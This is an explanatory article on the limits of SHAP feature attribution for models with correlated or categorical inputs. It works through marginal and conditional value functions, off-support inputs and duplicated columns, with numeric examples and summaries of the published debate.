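# Limits of SHAP feature attribution when inputs are correlated or of mixed type

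## What does a SHAP value measure?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of statistical and machine-learning models. It compares one prediction with a reference prediction (usually the model's average output) and divides the difference among the model's input variables. Each input's share is its SHAP value. Lloyd Shapley introduced the division rule in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a way to share the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and released the best-known software for it.

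People mostly use SHAP to find out which inputs matter most to a model. The results are easy to interpret when the inputs are numbers that vary independently, but few real tables are like that. For example, taller people tend to be heavier, and an occupation column holds names, which have no average. In such tables, the results depend on how the software fills in missing information, which rows it compares against and how the analyst has coded the categories, and a different choice can change how the inputs rank.

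### Sharing out one prediction

Suppose a model f estimates a patient's risk of some disease from M inputs, x = (x₁, …, x_M), and returns a number f(x). The output is 80 for one patient, the explained case, and the average output over all patients is 20. SHAP assigns each input a share of the 60-point difference.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a model with two inputs, fever and cough. Its output is 80 for patients with both symptoms and practically 0 for everyone else. The four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, learning about the fever first raises the expected output from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with a fever also cough. Learning about the cough then raises it from 40 to 80. In this order fever is credited with 20 points and cough with 40,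 and in the opposite order the amounts swap. Since there is no reason to prefer either order, it is natural to average them, which gives each symptom 30 points. The researchers showed this model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to split the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split.

The Shapley value is the same average for any number of inputs. Call any subset S of the inputs a coalition, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The function v is the value function. With N for the full set of inputs, the share of input i is

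$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The difference on the right is the change in expected output when input i is added to the coalition S. The fraction is the proportion of all M! possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. For a model with three inputs, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) gives input 1's SHAP value as the sum of a third of the change when it is added first, a sixth of the change when it is added after input 2 alone, a sixth of the change when it is added after input 3 alone, and a third of the change when it is added last.

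Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the prediction minus the reference prediction, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same change to every coalition they could join get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that changes no coalition's value gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each share is the sum of the shares in those two. The SHAP values of a model that adds up a thousand decision trees are therefore the sums of the values for the single trees.

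Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. The one that matters most in practice is consistency: if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, that input's share must not fall. Some older measures for tree models break this condition. If the model adds 10 points to the output for everyone with a cough, the average becomes 25 and the explained patient's prediction becomes 90. The Shapley formula now gives cough 35 points and fever 30. A heuristic that follows only the order of the splits in the tree gives cough 25 and fever 40, even though the change increased cough's effect on the output.

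The axioms make SHAP seem more settled than it is, because they all describe v. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) warn against reading them as statements about the model. For instance, the dummy axiom assigns zero to an input that never changes v, which is not the same as an input the model never uses. Shapley's proof establishes a unique sharing rule for a given v, but the analyst or the software chooses v.

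### Filling in the absent inputs

We have to choose values for the absent inputs because a trained model needs a value for every input. The risk model can't run on "fever: yes" alone. SHAP software therefore fills in the absent inputs with values from other rows of data, called the background data.

Herren and colleagues describe how to find the value of a coalition of inputs. If the case being explained is (t₁, t₂, t₃) and a background row is (b₁, b₂, b₃), the value of the coalition that contains inputs 1 and 3 is the model's output on the spliced row (t₁, b₂, t₃). Using a single background row takes little compute, but that row has to be chosen. An average row is one option, though it works badly for categories. Chen and colleagues give the example of a 0/1 column for sex, whose mean describes a person who is half female and half male. The usual practice is to repeat the splice with many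 background rows and average the outputs. Herren and colleagues show that the resulting SHAP values are the averages of the values from each background row taken alone.

With many rows, the procedure estimates the marginal value function:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here x_S is the explained case's values on the known inputs, S̄ is the set of absent inputs, X is a random draw from the population, and b⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th of n background rows. All the absent values in one splice come from the same row, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the known values because the procedure draws the row independently of them.

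The conditional value function does look:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional version of SHAP averages the model's output only over cases that match the explained case on the known inputs. For example, if a patient's weight is known but their body mass index is not, the marginal version uses every body mass index in the background data, while the conditional version uses only those plausible for someone of that weight.

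With no input known, both formulas equal the average prediction over the population, and with every input known, both equal f(x), so their SHAP values add up to the same total. When the inputs are independent, the formulas also agree with only some inputs known, because knowing those inputs doesn't change the distribution of the others, and both formulas average over that distribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the stronger claim that the two agree only under mutual independence. Independence is needed to guarantee agreement for every model. Without it, one prediction can have two different sets of SHAP values, although the two sets can coincide for a particular model.

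The marginal version is called "interventional" in the SHAP software, and some writers call the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula, but then assumed independence and used the marginal one to make the computation manageable.

### A linear model with two independent inputs

The simplest case in which all of this can be done by hand is a linear model. Take an invented one that predicts systolic blood pressure from age in years and salt intake in grams a day:

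f = 90 + 0.5 × age + 2 × salt

The background data consist of nine people, one for each combination of the ages 30, 50 and 70 with salt intakes of 6, 9 and 12 grams. Because each combination appears once, age and salt intake are independent. Their means are 50 years and 9 grams. The prediction to be explained is 137, for the 70-year-old who eats 6 grams.

| Inputs known | Average age in the splice | Average salt in the splice | v(S) |
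|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 9 | 133 |
| age | 70 | 9 | 143 |
| salt | 50 | 6 | 127 |
| both | 70 | 6 | 137 |

Age adds 10 points if it comes first (143 − 133) and 10 if it comes second (137 − 127), so its SHAP value is +10. Salt contributes −6 in either order. The two values sum to +4, the difference between the prediction of 137 and the average prediction of 133. The conditional version gives the same table because the three people aged 70 eat 6, 9 and 12 grams, which again averages to 9.

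In general, making input j known in a linear model replaces its mean by its actual value, whatever else is already known, so

$$\phi_j=w_j\,\bigl(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]\bigr)$$

where w_j is the coefficient. Lundberg and Lee state this result under the name Linear SHAP. They also give the model's constant term as the reference prediction, which holds only if every input averages zero. Here the constant is 90 and the reference is 133.

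So a SHAP value measures a departure from the background, in the units of the model's output. The value for salt is −6 because this person eats less salt than average. The coefficient is positive, so eating more salt still raises the predicted pressure. With the same model, the SHAP value for age would be exactly zero for a 50-year-old, and also for the 70-year-old if everyone in the background data were 70.

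### From single cases to a ranking

To rank inputs for a whole model, analysts compute SHAP values for many cases and average their sizes, ignoring the sign:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr|$$

A feature's global importance is the mean of its absolute SHAP values over the n cases explained. For the nine people above, the SHAP values are −10, 0 and +10 for age and −6, 0 and +6 for salt, with each value occurring three times. Age therefore scores 6.7 and salt 4, so age ranks first even though its coefficient is a quarter of salt's. Without the absolute values, both would score zero because the positive and negative values cancel.

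Averaging the absolute SHAP values of an input does not distinguish a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few people. Suppose a rare condition affects one person in a hundred and adds 50 points to the output of an additive model. Its SHAP value is +49.5 for the person who has it and −0.5 for everyone else, so its global importance is 0.99. An input that shifts every prediction up or down by 2 points ranks higher. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found effects of this kind in a mortality model for 14,407 Americans, where some medical tests with low global importance had large effects for particular people. They recommended beeswarm plots, which show every case as a dot, alongside the bar chart of averages.

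Published studies often present SHAP results mainly as a ranking of inputs. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a 2026 scoping review, found that 21 of the 22 studies that used a specific explanation method used SHAP. Most drew ranked bar or beeswarm plots, typically of 20 inputs. *Multi-horizon machine learning for population-level hypertension risk stratification in the UK Biobank*, also from 2026, used SHAP to pick out the top 15 inputs for each prediction task.

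Shapley values were used to explain predictions before 2017, but the amount of computation limited their use. A model with M inputs has 2ᴹ coalitions, which is over a million for 20 inputs. To reduce the computation, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, with one 0/1 variable per input to mark whether it is known. With the right weights, the regression coefficients are estimates of the SHAP values. The method works for any model, but it is slow on large tables and its estimates have sampling error.

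TreeSHAP, from the 2018 paper, removed both problems for models built from decision trees, which are very common on tabular data. Computing time for each tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added input. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds, and two leading tree packages, XGBoost and LightGBM, adopted the algorithm. This first version needs no separate background data. At a split on an absent input, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way, to roughly approximate the conditional value function. The current software also offers the marginal version for trees, for which the SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random background rows. Studies sometimes use fewer. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis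 C Stage Classification* condensed the training data into 30 background points for two of its five models.

### Kinds of input, and kinds of dependence

Continuous inputs, such as blood pressure and salt intake, can take any value on a scale. An ordinal input, such as cancer stage, has ordered levels with no fixed distance between them. A categorical input, such as blood group, has levels with no order. An input's cardinality is the number of distinct values it takes, which is four for the main blood groups and may be thousands for a continuous measurement.

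Many models accept only numbers, so analysts have to encode categories as numbers. The most common method is one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical input with one 0/1 column per category. A patient with blood group B gets a 1 in the column for B and a 0 in the columns for A, AB and O. (Dummy encoding leaves out one column, since the others determine it.) With one-hot encoding, the model has four inputs for blood group instead of one, so SHAP returns four values for it.

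Two inputs are dependent if learning one tells you something about the other. Correlation is only one form of dependence, and the usual coefficient measures straight-line relationships. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let Y be the square of X. Their correlation is exactly zero, yet X determines Y completely. Electricity demand can relate to temperature in a similar way, because it is high in both cold and hot weather. For SHAP, dependence matters even when correlation is zero. Once X is known to be 0, the conditional value function sets Y to 0, while the marginal one still averages over all values of Y, whose mean is two thirds. Correlations near zero therefore do not prove that the two versions agree.

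For unordered categories, the correlation coefficient is undefined until someone assigns them numbers, even though inputs such as city and region clearly depend on each other. One-hot encoding also creates new dependence, because a 1 in one column means a 0 in all the others. With three equally common categories, any two of the columns have a correlation of −0.5, even if the original input was independent of everything else in the table.

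## Why do correlated inputs have more than one set of SHAP values?

Conditional SHAP values account for the dependence between the known and absent inputs, while marginal SHAP values ignore it. Even a linear model with two correlated inputs shows how much the two can differ.

### Two inputs, worked through

Let the model be f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and let both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with correlation r. The average prediction is then 0.

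Suppose we know only x₁. The marginal version fills in x₂ from the whole population, where its mean is 0, so the expected output is b₁x₁. The conditional version fills in x₂ only from cases with the same x₁. Among those cases the mean of x₂ is r·x₁, so the expected output is b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁. The same reasoning applies if we know only x₂.

| Inputs known | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
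| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | b₁x₁ | b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁ |
| x₂ | b₂x₂ | b₂x₂ + r·b₁x₂ |
| both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

Two inputs can arrive in only two orders, so each SHAP value is the average of two changes. In the marginal column, x₁ adds b₁x₁ in either order, and the marginal SHAP values are simply b₁x₁ and b₂x₂. In the conditional column, x₁ adds b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁ if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds only b₁x₁ − r·b₁x₂, because x₂ has already given part of its contribution away. Averaging the two gives

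$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1-b_1x_2),\qquad \phi_2=b_2x_2+\frac{r}{2}\,(b_1x_2-b_2x_1)$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) and *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) give the same formula. The two correction terms are equal and opposite, so correlation moves credit from one input to the other without changing the total.

With b = (3, 1), r = 0.9 and a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the prediction is 5 and the marginal SHAP values are 3 and 2. The conditional values use the expected output given each input alone, which is 3.9 for x₁ and 7.4 for x₂. The second is high because a case with x₂ = 2 has x₁ = 1.8 on average, and the model multiplies x₁ by 3. The actual x₁ is only 1, so learning it second lowers the expected output from 7.4 to 5. The conditional value of x₁ is the average of +3.9 when it is learned first and −2.4 when it is learned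 second, which is 0.75, and x₂ gets the other 4.25.

So x₁ ranks first in one version and a distant second in the other, for the same model and the same case. The conditional values for this case tie at r = 0.2, and x₂ leads at any higher correlation, not just 0.9.

This case is somewhat unusual, though, because at r = 0.9 fewer than 1% of cases with x₁ = 1 have an x₂ of 2 or more. For the more typical case (1, 1), the conditional values are 2.1 and 1.9, in the same order as the marginal values but much closer together than their 3-to-1 ratio. The same happens when importance is averaged over the whole population. The two inputs have global importances of 2.39 and 0.80 with marginal values, and 1.84 and 1.56 with conditional values. With only these two inputs, the global order can never reverse, but the conditional gap shrinks toward zero as r approaches 1.

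### Credit for an input the model never uses

With b = (1, 0), the model is f = x₁. For the case (1, 1) with r = 0.9, the marginal SHAP values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For the conditional values, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, because a high x₂ suggests a high x₁, while learning it after x₁ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a value of 0.55 and x₂ a value of 0.45, even though the model does not use x₂.

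This can change a global ranking. Suppose the model is f = 1.2x₁ + x₃, where x₃ is another standard normal input, independent of the other two. The marginal version ranks x₁ first (0.96), x₃ second (0.80) and the unused x₂ last (0). The conditional version splits the credit for x₁ between x₁ and x₂, so x₃ ranks first (0.80), ahead of x₁ (0.60) and x₂ (0.43).

The dummy axiom still holds, as Rozenfeld points out, because x₂ does change v, but most users probably don't expect an unused input to get credit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found this effect in a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The fitting method kept only three of the ten inputs (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness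 could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden input.

Conditional SHAP values depend on which inputs are included in the calculation, even inputs the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which the values for the sum of two models differ from the sum of the values for each, and they also argue that conditional values therefore break linearity. However, their example explains each single model without the input it doesn't use. If both inputs are included throughout, the conditional expectations add up, and so do the SHAP values.

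Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health survey data on 25,535 people and a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit under conditional SHAP, and the other inputs' importance fell.

### The case for each version

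Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version by asking what causes the model's output. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. The attributes may influence one another in unknown ways, but the output depends only on the numbers entered, and any one of these can be changed without changing the rest. If we fix some of the numbers and let the others vary as they do in the population, the expected output is the marginal value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software uses the right formula even though their definition doesn't, and researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional formula more accurately are making it worse.

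Sundararajan and Najmi agree, with a reservation. They propose comparing the explained case with a single baseline row that the analyst chooses. When no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over many random baselines, which is the marginal version.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) argue for the conditional version in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They say v(S) should be a good guess at the prediction when we know only the inputs in S, and the conditional expectation is the best such guess by the usual squared-error standard. They object that the marginal version runs the model on unrealistic combinations of values, where its output may be meaningless. They compared the two versions on a mortgage-default model with 28 inputs, all summaries of customers' bank and credit-card accounts and many of them strongly correlated. For one customer, the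 variability of the credit-card balance had a positive SHAP value in one version and a negative value in the other.

In an appendix on the axioms, Aas and colleagues write that crediting an input with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". This is in some tension with their position, because the conditional version credits such an input whenever it is correlated with a useful one.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make what seems to me a better argument for conditional values. When inputs are closely related, many different formulas can give the same predictions. A developer can replace sex with a combination of other inputs that reveals it, and the model will still treat men and women differently. Frye and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned over $50,000. They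 trained it further with a penalty on using sex, and its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar. They conclude that conditional values measure how much a model depends on the information in an input, while marginal values depend on how the formula happens to use that input.

Experiments have done little to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about the right answer and each measured accuracy against its own. Janzing and colleagues tested marginal and conditional values on linear models, including models fitted to smartphone sensor data, and found the marginal values more accurate. But they measured accuracy against the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is the marginal SHAP value. Aas and colleagues used conditional values as the truth in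 their simulations. In one simulation with ten inputs, the usual marginal method had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method.

### The debate since 2020

Rozenfeld made a new argument against the conditional version in 2024, using SHAP values that follow an assumed causal graph. With two inputs, the conditional values are the average of the values from two incompatible graphs, one in which x₁ causes x₂ and one in which x₂ causes x₁. In the example above, the first graph gives 3.9 and 1.1, the second gives −2.4 and 7.4, and their average is 0.75 and 4.25. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and that nobody should use it for correlated inputs. In this view, the marginal version's problems with unrealistic inputs are practical, and better data or models can reduce them.

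This is a strong objection to reading conditional values causally, but it is less clearly an objection to reading them as Frye and colleagues do. A thermometer reading carries information about the weather without causing it. In the same way, a conditional value of 0.45 can correctly describe the information carried by an input the model doesn't use.

Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software packages use the marginal one. Recent releases of TreeSHAP also default to marginal values, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), whereas the R package shapr, which grew out of the work of Aas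 and colleagues, estimates conditional values. Instead of either version, *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) recommends value functions that replace the conditional expectation with a different kind of projection, one that explicitly accounts for the dependence between inputs.

According to Sarpong and Commey, which SHAP values to use depends on what you want to know. They describe the marginal values as measuring how the prediction would change if you forced an input to its baseline value, and the conditional values as measuring how the expected prediction changes when you observe the input. They ask authors to report which version they computed.

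### Testing "true to the model" and "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues had proposed a similar compromise in 2020, arguing that marginal values are "true to the model", conditional values are "true to the data", and each is right for some applications. They were replying in part to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which argued that Shapley values do not suit most of the purposes people use them for. The distinction is useful, but it works better for some questions than for others.

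Marginal SHAP values are the right choice for a developer who is debugging a model and wants to know which columns it uses. In the unused-input example, a conditional value of 0.45 would lead the developer to inspect a column that has no effect. But whether the model treats men and women differently is also a question about the model, and the marginal value of sex can be zero even when it does.

Marginal values can also fail to explain a single odd prediction. Frye and colleagues generated data with 20 inputs that normally agree with one another, plus a few outliers in which the first five inputs disagree with the rest. Their model detected every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five inputs the largest values. The marginal version got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. These errors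 arose because filling in absent inputs from other rows created new outliers. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

The conditional version has better evidence behind it when the goal is to find informative variables. Frye and colleagues predicted LSD use from ten yes/no questions about other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the questions. The average gain in accuracy from adding a question closely matched its conditional SHAP value in the full model. They also show that if a model predicts the true probabilities, the conditional v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs in S, which explains the match. This is not guaranteed for a poor model.

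Chen and colleagues compared conditional and marginal SHAP values on gene-activity data from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response from those 40, and fitted a lasso, a type of regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. But marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. So even when the goal is to find the genes behind a response, changing the model may be easier than changing the SHAP version.

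An input that is informative on its own may not be worth keeping alongside the others. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and only X₃ affects the outcome directly. Once you know X₃, the other two add no information about the outcome, but they still get positive Shapley values because each is informative on its own. Ranking inputs by Shapley value therefore can't, in general, identify the smallest sufficient set.

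Nor does either version show which variables affect the outcome in the world. *FADO* (2026) compared three common SHAP variants on simulated data with known causal effects, and found that they performed much alike. All three gave substantial credit to a decoy input that leaked information about the outcome but had no effect on it. (None of the three estimates the conditional distribution in full.)

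Chen and colleagues use advising loan applicants what to change as their example of being true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional SHAP values. They then set the top inputs in each ranking to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

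That result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value of an input equals the drop in the output when you set that input to its mean. (For logistic regression, the output is the log odds.) In the example with b = (3, 1), resetting x₁ lowers the prediction by 3 and resetting x₂ lowers it by 2, so x₁ is the better target and has the higher marginal SHAP value.

The guarantee fails when inputs interact. Kumar and colleagues describe an invented admissions rule based on gender g and department d, each coded as −1 or 1. The score is g + d − 2gd, and applicants with a score above zero get in. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 scores 0 and is rejected. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, both inputs have a SHAP value of exactly 0 in either version. Yet changing either input alone would raise the score to 2 and get the applicant in.

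The test also assumes that an applicant can change one input without changing the others. Someone who pays off a loan changes their debt, their monthly payments and perhaps their credit score together, and nobody can lower their age. As a partial remedy, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches the applicant on everything they can't change, so that those inputs receive no attribution.

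Even then, the advice is about the prediction, not the actual outcome. *CAS* (2026) expresses the difference in two formulas. SHAP divides up f(x) minus a reference prediction, while a person deciding what to do needs the expected difference in the actual outcome between two courses of action. An input can be highly predictive because it is a proxy for a cause of the outcome or a consequence of such a cause, and changing it may then do nothing. The prediction may be all that matters to a loan applicant who only wants to pass the bank's model, but a patient who wants to lower their blood pressure can't work out what to do from either set of SHAP values.

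## How can each version mislead when inputs are dependent?

When inputs depend on one another, many of the rows that the marginal version splices together are off-support inputs, meaning combinations of values that never or hardly ever occur in real data. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) lists some examples: a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, a person who finished high school before being born, and a resident of both Idaho and Los Angeles County. Even Rozenfeld, who defends the marginal version, mentions a person under 16 with a driver's licence.

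In some tables, nearly every splice combines values that cannot occur together. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a column computed from two others, X₃ = X₁ × X₂. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3, then x₃ has to be 6, but the marginal version draws x₃ from some other row and may run the model on (2, 3, −0.5). The same problem arises when a table includes body mass index along with height and weight, or a total along with its parts.

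The model still returns a number for such a row, but it had no similar rows to learn from in training, and no test set contains any to check the number against. A linear model extends its line, a decision tree returns the value of the leaf the row falls into, and a neural network may do almost anything. SHAP includes these outputs in its average.

### Three models that agree on every real case

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with even odds. The case to explain is (1, 1). Here are three models with their outputs on the two rows that occur and the two that don't:

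| Model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0), impossible | (0, 1), impossible | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 0 | 1 | 11 | −10 | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The models give the same output on every real row. In the third model, knowing x₁ = 1 gives a marginal v of 6, the average of the outputs on (1, 1) and (1, 0). Knowing x₂ = 1 gives −4.5, the average of 1 and −10. The average prediction is 0.5, so x₁ adds 5.5 if it comes first (6 − 0.5) and 5.5 if it comes second (1 − (−4.5)), while x₂ subtracts 5 either way. The prediction is half a point above average, but the two SHAP values are at least ten times that size. Models that match on every real row can have arbitrarily large SHAP values. For example, 101x₁ − 100x₂ also matches the others on those rows, and its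 values are 50.5 and −50.

The conditional version never uses the impossible rows. Given the value of either input, the prediction must be 1, so whichever input comes first gets the half point, and each averages 0.25 over the two orders.

Someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues could reply that these are three different models and that the marginal values describe each one correctly. This is a good reply if the inputs might later differ. For example, if they are two sensors that agree until one fails, the third model's output will jump to 11 or −10 when that happens, and its large marginal values correctly show this risk. If the inputs can never differ, the values describe how the formula behaves on inputs that never occur.

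Rozenfeld expects better data or models to reduce such problems. More data of the same kind would not help here, because the row (1, 0) never occurs. A different training procedure might help. Ridge regression, for example, which penalises large coefficients, would give the two inputs equal weights of nearly a half, and the marginal values would then be close to 0.25 each.

Frye and colleagues show that the example generalizes. Suppose d underlying quantities determine n inputs, with d smaller than n and almost no noise. Real rows then satisfy n − d equations. We can write each equation with zero on the right side, so adding any multiple of the left side to any of the model's inputs gives a new formula with the same output on all real rows. In the example above, n is 2, d is 1 and the only equation is x₁ − x₂ = 0. Adding ten times the left side to the model x₁ gives x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), which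 is 11x₁ − 10x₂.

When equations link the inputs, different formulas can give the same predictions on every row that satisfies those equations. Their marginal SHAP values can still differ, because the marginal method splices together values from different rows, and the resulting rows can break the equations. Marginal values can therefore fail to show that a model relies on a sensitive input. Conditional SHAP values are the same for all of these formulas because they average only over rows that satisfy the equations.

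Apart from computed columns, few real inputs satisfy exact equations, and when relationships are noisier, the models can differ less without anyone noticing. Yeh, Lee and colleagues also qualify the claim about conditional values in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022). Two models that differ only on rare rows can still have very different conditional values for a case with rare input values, because the conditional average for that case covers only rare rows.

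### What off-support outputs do to the results

Marginal SHAP values can be nonzero even when the model gives the same output for every real case, because they also depend on its outputs for impossible inputs. Mase and colleagues describe three 0/1 inputs for which the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common. The function x₁x₂(1 − x₃) equals 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for the rest. For the case (1, 1, 1), the marginal SHAP values are about +0.10, +0.10 and −0.19, while the conditional values are all zero. The marginal values are nonzero because, when only x₁ and x₂ are known, three of the seven background rows supply x₃ = 0, which creates the impossible combination.

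The errors don't necessarily average out over many cases. Frye and colleagues use a signed global measure instead of the usual average of absolute values. For each case, they explain the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so an input's average SHAP value can be read as its share of the model's accuracy. They consider a model that predicts death from the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, but among equally sick patients, those with more treatment die slightly less often. The marginal version gives treatment a negative share, as if the model would be more accurate without it, because it puts too much weight on rare combinations such as mild disease with intensive treatment. The conditional version gives both inputs positive shares. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative marginal share in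 real data, for a neural network that classified abalone (a shellfish) as young or old from closely related measurements of length and weight.

The extent of this damage is less clear in ordinary tables with moderate correlations. In a Bank of England staff blog post, *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) generated tables of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, with an outcome that was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They trained four kinds of model and ranked the inputs with SHAP and three other methods, repeating the process 500 times. With independent inputs, the rankings nearly matched the true weights. With correlated inputs, whose median absolute correlation was only about 0.20, the typical rank agreement for the top ten inputs fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In some runs it was negative.

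These poor results for SHAP can reflect both errors in describing the models and differences between the models and the process that generated the data. The true ranking comes from the weights that generated the data, which the models may not have learned. A random forest can rely on one correlated input instead of another and predict about as well, and this test would count a perfectly accurate description of that forest as an error. The experiment is good evidence against reading a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives the outcome, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from off-support inputs.

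Some implementations draw each absent input separately, which makes the splices even less realistic because the absent values no longer fit one another either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this amplifies the problem, but the analysts in its study rated this variant the clearest, so users' impressions are unlikely to reveal the fault. *RelShap* (2026) instead looks up absent values in a table of consistent combinations. The lookup fails when the table lacks the values a case needs.

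### How a copied column changes the conditional ranking

The conditional version avoids impossible rows, but columns the model ignores can affect its attributions, most strongly when one column is an exact copy of another.

Let a and b be independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, so both have a mean of zero. For the model f = a + 1.5b and the case (1, 1), both versions give SHAP values of 1 for a and 1.5 for b. Now someone adds a column c that is an exact copy of b. The model does not use c.

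| Inputs known | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 1 |
| b, c or both | 1.5 |
| a, together with b, c or both | 2.5 |

Input a still adds 1 in every order. Whichever of b and c arrives earlier adds 1.5, and the other adds nothing. Each arrives earlier in half of the orders, so each gets 0.75. Input a now ranks first with a value of 1, although neither the model nor its predictions have changed. Each input's value has the same size for every case in this example, so the global ranking changes too. A second copy would reduce b's value to 0.5.

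Marginal values would still be 1 for a and 1.5 for b, with 0 for the copy, c. But a copy is only sure to leave marginal values unchanged if the model ignores it. If c had been in the training data, ridge regression would have split the weight between b and c, and the marginal version would also have ranked a first.

Without interactions, b and its copy c share the credit b had before, and scoring them as one input would restore the 1.5. With interactions, a copy also changes the credit of other inputs. Take the model f = a × b with the same data and case. Knowing only one input doesn't help predict the product, so a and b get 0.5 each. Adding the copy raises a's credit to 0.67 and leaves b and c with 0.17 each, or 0.33 together.

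Kumar and colleagues give the general formula. Write Δ(a | ∅) for what a adds when it comes first and Δ(a | b) for what it adds once b is known. Then

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\,\Delta(a\mid\varnothing)+\tfrac12\,\Delta(a\mid b)\quad\text{without the copy,}$$

$$\phi_a=\tfrac13\,\Delta(a\mid\varnothing)+\tfrac23\,\Delta(a\mid b)\quad\text{with it.}$$

With two inputs, a comes before b in half of the orders. When c, a copy of b, is included, a comes before both in only a third. The copy adds no information, but it makes a more likely to come after the information in b. If b and c are strongly correlated rather than identical, the effect is similar but weaker.

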